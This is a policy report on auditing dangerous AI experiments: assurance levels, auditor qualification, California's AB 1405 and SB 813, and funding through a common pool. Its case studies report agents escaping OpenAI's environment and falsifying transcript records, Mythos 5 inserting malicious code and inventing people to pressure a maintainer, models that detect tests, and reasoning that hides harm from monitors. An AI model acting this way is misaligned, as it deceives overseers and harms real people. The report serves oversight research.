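An AAL-2 audit is probably not enough to approve using a model to develop its successor, because the commercial reward for concealing a problem could be very large and AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is running a sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 would suit the decision better, but no auditor can yet provide it. Until one can, a regulator that approves such work should say openly that it is partly trusting the developer.

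### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The July inquiry shows how much an outside team can do in a few days. METR's Wijk and Cotra worked on it with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July 2026, and they made two more two-day visits in August. They interviewed nine researchers and read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board.

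The extra visits changed the findings. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of a project. On the third visit they had a much larger set of transcripts and learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

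Wijk and colleagues tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing small pieces, so they estimated that they had a little over 90% of what the agents had done there.

The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. For example, one copy missed a large amount of data while making a chart. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation,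 accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, they had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments of this kind and could have missed more skilful tampering.

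The investigators couldn't question the internal prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. OpenAI also limited them to publishing 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and removed some details of how it had trained the prototype. For other questions, the company used other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which it engaged to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

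The inquiry doesn't fit neatly into any assurance level. The investigators saw far more records than an AAL-1 auditor normally would, but they had much less time than AAL-2 requires and examined only one incident. Their conclusions about what the agents did are fairly strong because they could check the reasoning against thousands of messages.

### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a document review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR examined the argument between 6 March and 27 April, with access to some unpublished material. It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it.

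Most of Anthropic's own tests were no longer informative because they had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% or 49% would have given the same answer. This makes the survey a poor basis for calling the risk of a catastrophe very low.

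Five employees initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, but didn't follow up in the same way with people whose answers were reassuring. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Readers could not have found this mistake from the published report alone.

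METR also pointed out that showing a model couldn't completely replace researchers didn't rule out the danger. The model could still greatly speed up AI research, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown the model's limits and the public had used it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator deciding on an unreleased prototype wouldn't have that public record. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. In an approval system, a regulator given evidence of that quality should ask for more information.

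The procedure has features worth copying. For each main claim, METR separately graded the evidence, the reasoning and its own agreement, so readers could see where it agreed with a conclusion but found the argument weak. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a full draft on 14 April. It also published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

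Anthropic's control over publication is less suitable. The company could have vetoed the entire review, although it removed nothing and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details. Outside review also remains optional in many cases. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hasn't done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

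### Models that recognise tests

Some errors would remain even with better access and more time. A model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, encountered this problem at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They were studying why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July.

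They took the model's record from just before the attack and had it summarised, as long-running agents routinely do to save space. They then edited the summary and let the model continue with simulated tools and no internet connection. Some edits added evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. By changing only the summary, they could see which facts affected the model's behaviour.

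The added evidence changed Mythos 5's answers more than its actions. After about four edits, when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the investigators also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An auditor who only asked a model how it would behave could therefore be badly misled.

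Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did much better than Mythos 5, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected more often that it was being tested. A low attack rate could mean the model is safer or merely better at spotting tests. An auditor should report how often the model mentioned being tested, and shouldn't treat a clean result as strong evidence of safety if the model did so regularly.

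Bad behaviour is more informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking it seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation, since some models also say this during real use.

### Reasoning that auditors can't rely on

Auditors can often learn why a model acted by reading the reasoning it writes while it works. Reading GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. This method fails if the developer withholds the reasoning or the model doesn't write it down.

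Written reasoning can also be wrong in a way that makes a harmful act look innocent. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, on grounds that didn't support the claim. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in an earlier set of incidents, one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

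Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An auditor searching transcripts for signs of guilty intent would have missed many of the attacks. Auditors should look first for harmful actions, then use the reasoning to help explain them.

### Changes after the audit

A company may make an audit out of date without changing the model itself, for example by giving it a new tool, loosening a filter or changing its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

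Enforcing this requires someone to notice the change. An AAL-2 auditor can record a statistical fingerprint of the model's outputs and use it later to check that the company is still running the same model. Software can compare the test environment's settings with those in the audit at the start of each run. In the sample test, if an engineer adds a forty-first website to the filter's approved list, the run shouldn't start until the auditor has looked at the change.

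### When the auditor's test is the danger

AISI is one of the world's most experienced testers of AI models, but its July test still got out of control. Its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break into them, across 122 runs. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

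In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations 19 times in total, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, the attack on the software project, the model also invented several people to press the maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no evidence of real-world harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

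Anthropic's four incidents also occurred during security tests built by an outside company, the same partner in each case. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

Auditors' tests should therefore need approval on the same terms as developers' tests. A reviewer might well have prevented the AISI incident. OpenAI's agents escaped through software flaws that nobody knew about, but AISI's application would have shown that its agents had open internet access and no filters. A reviewer could have asked why the agents needed the whole internet when the access was meant for downloading tools. The reviewer could also have asked who would watch the runs, and found that the institute had no monitoring designed for the test.

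AISI has since drawn similar lessons, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In some of the July runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the limits. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI says that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

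Requiring a full audit of every auditor's test would lead to an endless chain of audits. It would be simpler for the regulator to license a few secure test facilities, inspect them regularly, and let accredited auditors run ordinary tests there after giving notice. An auditor who wanted to remove safeguards and connect a strong model to the internet would need specific permission, and another auditor would check the plan. The regulator should make that decision itself, because a developer with the power to refuse "unsafe" tests could block an audit it didn't like.

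## Who is qualified to audit

Reputation is a poor guide to an auditor's competence, as AISI's July test showed. Before relying on an auditor's opinion, a regulator needs to know which skills the work requires and have a way to check that the auditor has them.

### What an audit team has to be able to do

An audit of a dangerous experiment draws on six kinds of skill. Regulators could test all of them with practical exercises, such as those suggested below.

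| Competence | What the team uses it for | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and evaluation | Judging whether a test score reflects the model's real ability | Supply results in which poor tools held the score down, and ask what the score proves |
| Computer security | Finding routes out of the test environment and ways past the monitor | Give the team two days in a copy of an environment with a hidden route out |
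| The relevant hazard, such as biology or hacking | Judging how much harm the experiment could do | Ask a biologist to rank a model's answers by danger, including some that sound expert but would fail in a laboratory |
| Risk analysis | Checking estimates and the assumptions that connect them | Supply a safety case that wrongly treats two safeguards as independent |
| Audit method and evidence | Tracing claims back to raw records and noticing what is missing | Supply logs with several runs removed, and staff to interview |
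| Handling of secrets | Protecting model weights, trade secrets and dangerous findings | Have outsiders try to break into the auditor's own systems |

How much skill an auditor needs depends on what the regulator wants from the audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a company's claims, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise. Rerunning a developer's own test is much easier than designing a better one. A company without a virologist can't tell whether the virologist it hires is competent.

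Experience auditing ordinary software is of limited help in auditing AI. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813, explains that software auditors usually expect to inspect the code, but that an AI model's code often won't reveal how the model reached its answer. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a single successful test proves little. Software auditors who move to AI would have to learn how to draw conclusions from repeated trials.

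### Why a team, and what its leader must judge

Hardly anyone could pass all six tests. Someone who can break out of an isolated computer has probably never grown a virus, and may be bad at interviewing engineers. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), the international standard for bodies that audit how companies manage AI, lets a team meet many of its requirements together because one person may not have all the necessary skills. Each auditor must still know about AI, management systems and the principles of auditing.

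Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants a much broader team. He told Krywko that an audit team should match the development team role for role, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. Matching every role at a large developer would make the audit enormous. For a single experiment, it should be enough to match the roles that the safety case depends on. In the sample test of 200 bug-fixing agents, the audit team would need counterparts to the people who built the website filter, set up the monitor and would shut the agents down, but not an expert on the model's voice interface.

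The lead auditor signs the opinion but doesn't have to be the best at any of the six skills. Their main job is to work out how the specialists' findings affect one another. In the sample safety case, a security specialist might judge the filter sound and a machine-learning specialist might judge the monitor sound. The lead auditor then has to ask whether an agent that got past one would also get past the other.

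The leader must also judge when missing evidence is serious enough to justify withholding an opinion, and whether a developer's comment on the draft corrects a mistake or hides a problem. An examiner could test this by giving the candidate conflicting memos from several specialists and an hour to question those specialists, then sending in a company lawyer who wants a milder conclusion.

### Checking people, organisations and engagements

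A regulator can check auditors in three stages. The first is individual qualification, which shows that a person has particular skills. The second is accreditation, in which a higher body checks that an organisation can assemble competent teams, protect secrets and review its own reports before releasing them. The third is permission for a particular engagement, which the regulator gives if the proposed team suits the experiment.

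An auditor can meet one requirement and fail another. Suppose an accredited firm known for its work in biology takes on the bug-fixing test because its biologists are available. The accreditation is valid and the biologists are excellent, but nobody on the team can attack the filter. A check of the engagement would catch this problem. A security researcher working alone might have all the skill the test requires but keep the developer's secrets on an unencrypted laptop.

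Separate gates also let the regulator choose a proportionate penalty. If one employee copies last year's findings into a new report, the regulator can bar that employee without shutting down an organisation that several developers rely on. Accreditation should name the hazards an organisation can assess and the highest assurance level it can provide.

The engagement check could be quick. The auditor would list the team members, the claims each will examine and any recent work for the developer, and the regulator would have a few days to object. Under ISO's standard, the certification body must decide which skills a client's audit needs before it picks the team. For an experiment that needs full approval, the regulator, not the auditor, should decide which skills are needed.

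### California's two laws

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public register of these auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some of them as "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). The Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department, will run both schemes.

#### AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the law's text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. An audit under the White House accord would therefore probably not count unless it also checked compliance with a law such as SB 53.

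An auditor registers by paying a fee and sending the agency its business details, a list of the laws it audits under, any certificates it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It may black out trade secrets. The law doesn't require an exam, a minimum amount of experience or a trial audit. The register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse any auditor.

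Stricter duties apply once the audit begins. The people assigned to it must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. The auditor can't review its own earlier work, and the law also limits hiring between auditors and the companies they examine. In the report, the auditor must disclose anything within the scope that it didn't assess and any serious gaps in evidence or access. It must keep the supporting documents for at least 10 years.

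Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do so. The agency may then investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

AB 1405 lets almost anyone become an auditor and relies on complaints to remove incompetent ones. Complaints seem likely to be rare, because the law requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company, which has little reason to object to a careless report that finds nothing wrong. An approval system would work better in this respect, because the regulator would read every report and could notice bad work itself.

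The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and team competence if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency, investigates complaints about them. The profession's standards require competence and due care, but the board would probably need outside help to decide whether an accounting firm had tested an escape monitor properly.

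#### SB 813

SB 813 could become more demanding of auditors because the state chooses which ones to designate. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

Applicants will have to submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check their application. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI model, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Once designated, an IVO reports every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding.

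The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must consider false statements in applications or reports, poor records, conflicts of interest, failure to follow standards, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's competence or integrity. Under that last ground, the agency could act on bad work even if the auditor had broken no specific rule.

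No developer has to hire an IVO, so designation won't directly affect experiments. The minimum criteria refer to an AI model "in operation", so it is unclear whether the agency will check that an applicant can review a test before it begins, which is the skill an approval system needs most.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill shortly before it passed. It objected that applicants wouldn't need a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. The final law doesn't require any of these, so the objection still applies unless the agency adds them to its criteria.

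The group's position is a little awkward because it had just welcomed amendments that removed the state's duty to write minimum safety standards, and it is harder to test an auditor's competence when the state hasn't said what the auditor should check. The group would also rather have companies carry out impact assessments than hire outside auditors. An earlier draft also provided for an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

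Both California laws will also come too late for the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors. The criteria for IVOs are due a year after that deadline, and registration becomes compulsory two years after it. Governor Newsom says he has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and professional certificates

ISO's standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has more definite entry requirements than either California law. It applies to certification bodies, which check whether a company's arrangements for managing AI comply with a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Certification bodies must now follow ISO/IEC 42006 to be accredited for this work, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025).

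Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors must also complete 24 hours of training and have recently completed at least ten audit days or three management-system audits under supervision. People who review reports or hear appeals must meet the same criteria. A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three such audits.

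ISO relaxed its rules for audit leaders because few people had audited AI management before. For up to two years after 2025, leaders can substitute three information-security audits for the three AI-management audits they would otherwise need. Some concession was probably unavoidable, since BSI calls AI-management certification a new market.

Someone could meet all these requirements without ever having tried to get an agent out of an isolated environment. A team must know about subjects such as risk management, data quality and bias, but it need not know how to bring out a model's hidden abilities or tell whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The standard is useful for judging whether a company has a sound process for managing AI, but a company with one could still run a dangerous test badly.

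One of its rules would suit an approval system well. Before an audit, the certification body must ask what confidential information the client intends to withhold. If the body can't audit adequately without that information, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access. A regulator could apply this rule to a developer that refuses to show an auditor its incident records.

Professional certificates test individuals instead of organisations. ISACA, an association of technology auditors, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. Passing its multiple-choice exam is decent evidence that an experienced auditor has learned the basics of AI, but it can't show whether the person would find a hidden route out of a test environment.

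### Standards written by evaluators

Organisations that test frontier models have started writing rules for their own work. Several formed the AI Evaluator Forum, which planned to release a standard for independent evaluations at its public launch, according to Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters of the forum's standard, AEF-1.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms embedded evaluators need. The signatories want evaluators to keep editorial control, reach the company's board directly and have the same access as highly privileged employees. They also ask developers to bring in several organisations with "deep relevant technical expertise" in different risks, and to let those organisations publish their disagreements.

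The letter doesn't explain how anyone would check that expertise. Its conditions would help skilled and unskilled evaluators equally. The signatories also include the heads of several evaluation organisations, who have an interest in the rules on who can audit. A regulator could adopt the letter's terms on access and transparency while setting its own tests of skill.

Governments have also begun to issue guidance for third-party evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Shared guidance could let an auditor accredited in one country work in another without being accredited again.

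| Scheme | Who admits the auditor | Main evidence | Does it test skill in judging dangerous experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (registration required from 2029) | California's Government Operations Agency | Business details and a written procedure | No |
| SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | The same agency | Qualifications, methods, staff and independence | It could, depending on the criteria |
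| ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body | Education, work history, training and supervised audits | No; it tests process and general experience |
| Professional certificates | A professional association | An exam, and often an earlier qualification | No; they test general knowledge |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators adopt it themselves | Terms for independent evaluation | No |

### How many people can do the work

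No official count exists of organisations able to audit a dangerous AI experiment, but the speakers listed for the AI Evaluator Forum's launch give a rough idea of the field. Apart from university researchers, they came from METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Including government institutes and a few security firms, perhaps a dozen organisations worldwide could make a serious attempt. Fewer could lead an audit covering several hazards, since some specialise in one, as SecureBio does in biology.

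Organizations working on AI audits draw their staff from universities, government and the developers themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, is a computer scientist at Berkeley. Conrad Stosz was acting director of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage led policy work at OpenAI before founding AVERI. Former employees of a developer know where problems tend to go unnoticed, though they may also have friends there. Accounting and security firms could supply people who know how to handle evidence, if machine-learning specialists worked alongside them.

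An approval system for the six developers in the earlier example might need roughly 30 full-time auditors. If each developer's standing AAL-2 audit occupied eight people for six months, the six audits would take 24 person-years. Checking 15 full-approval experiments with five people for two weeks each would take another 150 person-weeks, and checking 45 less dangerous ones with three people for a week each would take 135. At 44 working weeks a year, those checks would add about six and a half person-years.

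Thirty people is a small number for an industry this rich, but they would have to be ones the developers also want to hire. Other governments will compete for them too. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint call for independent AI evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026).

AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the July inquiry at OpenAI. But auditors need to be skilled enough to catch its errors, so AI reduces the need for junior staff more than the need for experts.

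#### Strict rules and a short list of auditors

Strict entry rules would exclude weak auditors, but they could leave developers with very few to hire. If the state demanded a long record of comparable audits, as the Business Software Alliance's objection suggests, even METR might struggle to qualify, because so few comparable audits have taken place. Developers would then wait months for the one or two organisations that passed. The regulator would also be reluctant to expel an approved auditor, however poor its work became, because approvals might stop.

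Loose rules create a different problem, because a developer could choose the least capable auditor on the list and get a report that looked the same as a good one.

Provisional accreditation would be a reasonable middle course. A new organisation could audit less dangerous experiments on its own and join full-approval audits under an experienced leader. Its accreditation would lapse after two years unless it passed a practical test. The regulator could also lend specialists, perhaps from a government institute, to teams that lacked them. It shouldn't relax the security rules, because an auditor that leaks a model's weights can't get them back.

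The law also needs to specify what happens when no qualified team is free. At the full-approval level, it shouldn't copy the EU Code of Practice's exception for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, because developers would then benefit from a shortage of auditors. If their most dangerous experiments had to wait for a qualified team, developers would have a reason to help pay for training more auditors.

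### Testing auditors with planted flaws

The most direct way to test whether a team can recognise a badly planned experiment is to give it one to audit. None of the schemes in the table requires this. The accreditation body would write a realistic application, including logs, software and people to interview, and hide flaws in it without telling the team how many.

The examiners could base the flaws on incidents from 2026. One flaw could be an internal download service that agents can use to pass messages, as they did at OpenAI. Another could be a staff survey whose answers are too vague to support its conclusion, like the one METR criticised at Anthropic. The examiners would need to change the details, since candidates will have read about the originals. They should also include harmless things that look suspicious, so that a team can't get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

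A single test can't separate good teams from mediocre ones very reliably. Suppose a test contains 20 equally difficult flaws and the pass mark is 16. A team with a 90% chance of finding each flaw passes about 96% of the time, but a team with a 70% chance still passes about 24% of the time. Requiring a pass on two separate tests cuts the weaker team's chance to about 6%, while the stronger team still passes both about 92% of the time. Some flaws should also count for more than others, so that a team that misses an open route to the internet fails even if it finds the other 19.

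People may work harder than usual when they know they are taking an exam, so the regulator could get a more realistic result by planting a flaw in a real audit. For example, it could arrange for the auditor's copy of the logs to include a false record of the monitor catching an escape, and see whether the team traces it. As a partial precedent, clinical laboratories in the United States must regularly analyse samples whose contents they don't know, and handle them as they would a patient's.

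Before a flaw is planted in a real audit, the regulator should file a sealed description of it, so that the developer can't later pass off a genuine problem as part of the test. As few people as possible at the developer should know about the flaw, in case one of them warns the auditor. The regulator would have to reveal the flaw before the auditor signed its opinion, or the false record could affect the decision about the experiment.

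Examiners can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of, so a team with a high score might still have missed the unknown software flaws behind OpenAI's July incident. The cases will also leak as teams talk to one another, so the accreditation body would have to write new ones every year, which would be expensive. A team that fails should still get a second attempt on a fresh case, and it shouldn't lead a full-approval audit until it passes.

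## Who appoints, pays and disciplines the auditor

An audit team that finds every flaw planted in a test may still write a lenient report about a real developer if that developer can replace it next year. An approval system has to settle who chooses the auditor, who pays, who can end the contract, and what happens when a report turns out to be wrong.

### Four ways to hire an auditor

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the auditor | What a harsh report costs the auditor |
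|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | The developer | The next contract, future access, and perhaps work for other developers |
| Developers pay into a pool and the regulator assigns | The regulator, for stated reasons | Little, if future assignments depend on accuracy |
| The state employs the auditors | The agency, under its employment rules | Little money, but possibly political trouble or a later job in the industry |
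| An insurer commissions the audit | The insurer | Little, unless the insurer fears losing the developer's business |

Developers now choose most of their own outside evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four on 16 November 2026, on terms the evaluators could only accept or decline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

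A developer can withhold access as well as money, so even the unpaid investigators of the July attack worded parts of their report with future invitations in mind. In its letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators receive no reward that depends on their findings, have no other significant business with the developer, and have funding they can count on after an unflattering report. The last condition is the hardest to meet when the developer pays, because even if the fee is flat, renewal of the contract might depend on what the audit found.

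If developers pay into a common pool, no single developer can cut off an auditor's income. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common AI Assessment Fund because philanthropy, which has funded the work so far, is too unpredictable to support it. The Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members and provide the first money. But the Forum belongs to the developers, who could still agree to keep the fund small. In an approval system, the law should set the levy and the regulator should spend it. At the minimum price Brundage and colleagues give for an AAL-2 audit, a levy of $1.5 million on each of six developers would pay for their standing audits and leave $3 million for checks on individual experiments.

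State employment gives the developer even less influence over auditors, but the agency has to compete with developers for staff. It also exposes auditors to pressure from ministers. A government that wants its national champion to beat foreign rivals might reassign an auditor whose report stops a training run. Assigned private auditors have some protection from this, since an official would have to explain why a firm with an accurate record had stopped getting work.

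Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. They already employ or hire engineers to inspect boilers and ships. But an insurer cares only about the losses it would have to cover, and every policy has a limit. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. It may also exclude catastrophes from the policy. Insurer-commissioned audits are therefore better suited to damage on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in than to the disasters that an approval system mainly exists to prevent. A rich developer could also go without insurance unless the law required it.

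For experiments that need full approval, the pool is the best of the four options. The developer could still hire consultants to help write the assessment, but those consultants should not audit it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for changing who hires the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. A private auditor measures the plant's air and water pollution and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can fine the plant's owners or shut the plant down. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

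*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test, run with the board, of a different arrangement. The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules. The other 240 continued to hire auditors as before.

The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
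- Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave some profit.
- Engineers from independent technical institutes returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the legal limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would keep their clients out of trouble.

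Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both the old and new rules during the same period. They reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so their skill and equipment can't explain the difference.

Plants in the treatment group also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. The reductions came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which risked the most from an honest report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015.

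The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A legislature that copied the central pool but left out the re-checks couldn't count on the same result.

### What would work for AI, and what would not

Assignment and central payment would transfer easily to AI, though assignment would be less random. The AI field has perhaps a dozen auditors, far fewer than Gujarat had. Once the regulator has excluded those with conflicts of interest or no expertise in the relevant hazard, two or three may remain. A developer could often guess which auditor it would get, but it still couldn't choose, and the auditor wouldn't depend on the developer for the next job.

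Re-checking an auditor's work is much harder for AI experiments than for pollution. An engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions a few days later and learn whether the auditor's figure was about right, but no instrument can measure a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. Suppose auditors approve 15 experiments a year, rating the risk of each at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 86%, compared with 98.5% if the auditors were right, so such a year is almost no evidence that their ratings were correct. Even after ten years and 150 experiments, there would still be about a 22% chance that no catastrophe had occurred.

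But a second team can re-measure many of the facts behind the estimate. In the sample test of 200 bug-fixing agents, it could recount the staged escapes, compare the filter's settings with those in the audit report, and look for missing logs. If it repeated three of the year's 15 full-approval audits, chosen at random, each audit would have a one in five chance of being repeated. The first auditor shouldn't learn whether its audit was chosen until it has signed its opinion.

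The regulator could pay a bonus for accuracy on these points. For instance, each auditor could predict what share of a fresh set of staged escapes the monitor would catch. Suppose one predicts 60%, another predicts 90%, and the second team's test gives 55%. If each prediction is scored by the square of its error, the first auditor scores 0.0025 and the other 0.1225, so the first would earn the bonus. Under this rule, an auditor who expects 60% gets the best expected score by saying 60%, and giving a gloomier figure to look tough would worsen that score.

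If the second team uses the same test methods as the first, both may miss the same problem and look accurate. An auditor might also spend all its time on the parts that affect its bonus and neglect the harder question of whether the filter and the monitor could fail together. The regulator should keep the bonus small, vary what the second team checks, and read the rest of the report to judge it.

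Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because a regulator could punish them. Honest audits of AI experiments would have little effect if the regulator approved the experiments whatever the audits found.

### When to use an internal and an external auditor

A developer's internal auditors know more than an outside team, but they share an employer with the people they check. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) presents a mathematical model of when it is worth using both internal and external auditors.

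The model has an owner, a manager and two possible auditors. Only the manager knows whether he or she is highly productive. Output depends on productivity and effort, so a productive manager can slack off and blame poor results on circumstances. An audit gives the owner evidence of the truth, but the evidence may be wrong. The owner can punish the manager only up to a limit. The internal auditor costs less than the external auditor but may take a bribe to hide a bad finding, which the external auditor never does.

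The owner benefits from using both auditors when an external audit costs too much to order every time but the penalties are large enough for an occasional one to deter collusion. If external audits were free, the owner would have no reason to risk using an internal auditor who can be bribed, and if they were extremely expensive, the owner would have to do without them. The internal auditor reports first. When that report clears the manager, the owner sometimes sends the external auditor to check it. These checks catch some dishonest managers and give the internal auditor a reason not to cover for the others.

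A simplified calculation shows how the penalty and the frequency of checks depend on each other. Suppose a developer and its internal auditor together gain *G* by hiding a problem. An external check comes with probability *p*, finds the problem with probability *q*, and costs the two of them *L* if it does. Hiding the problem pays when

*G* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

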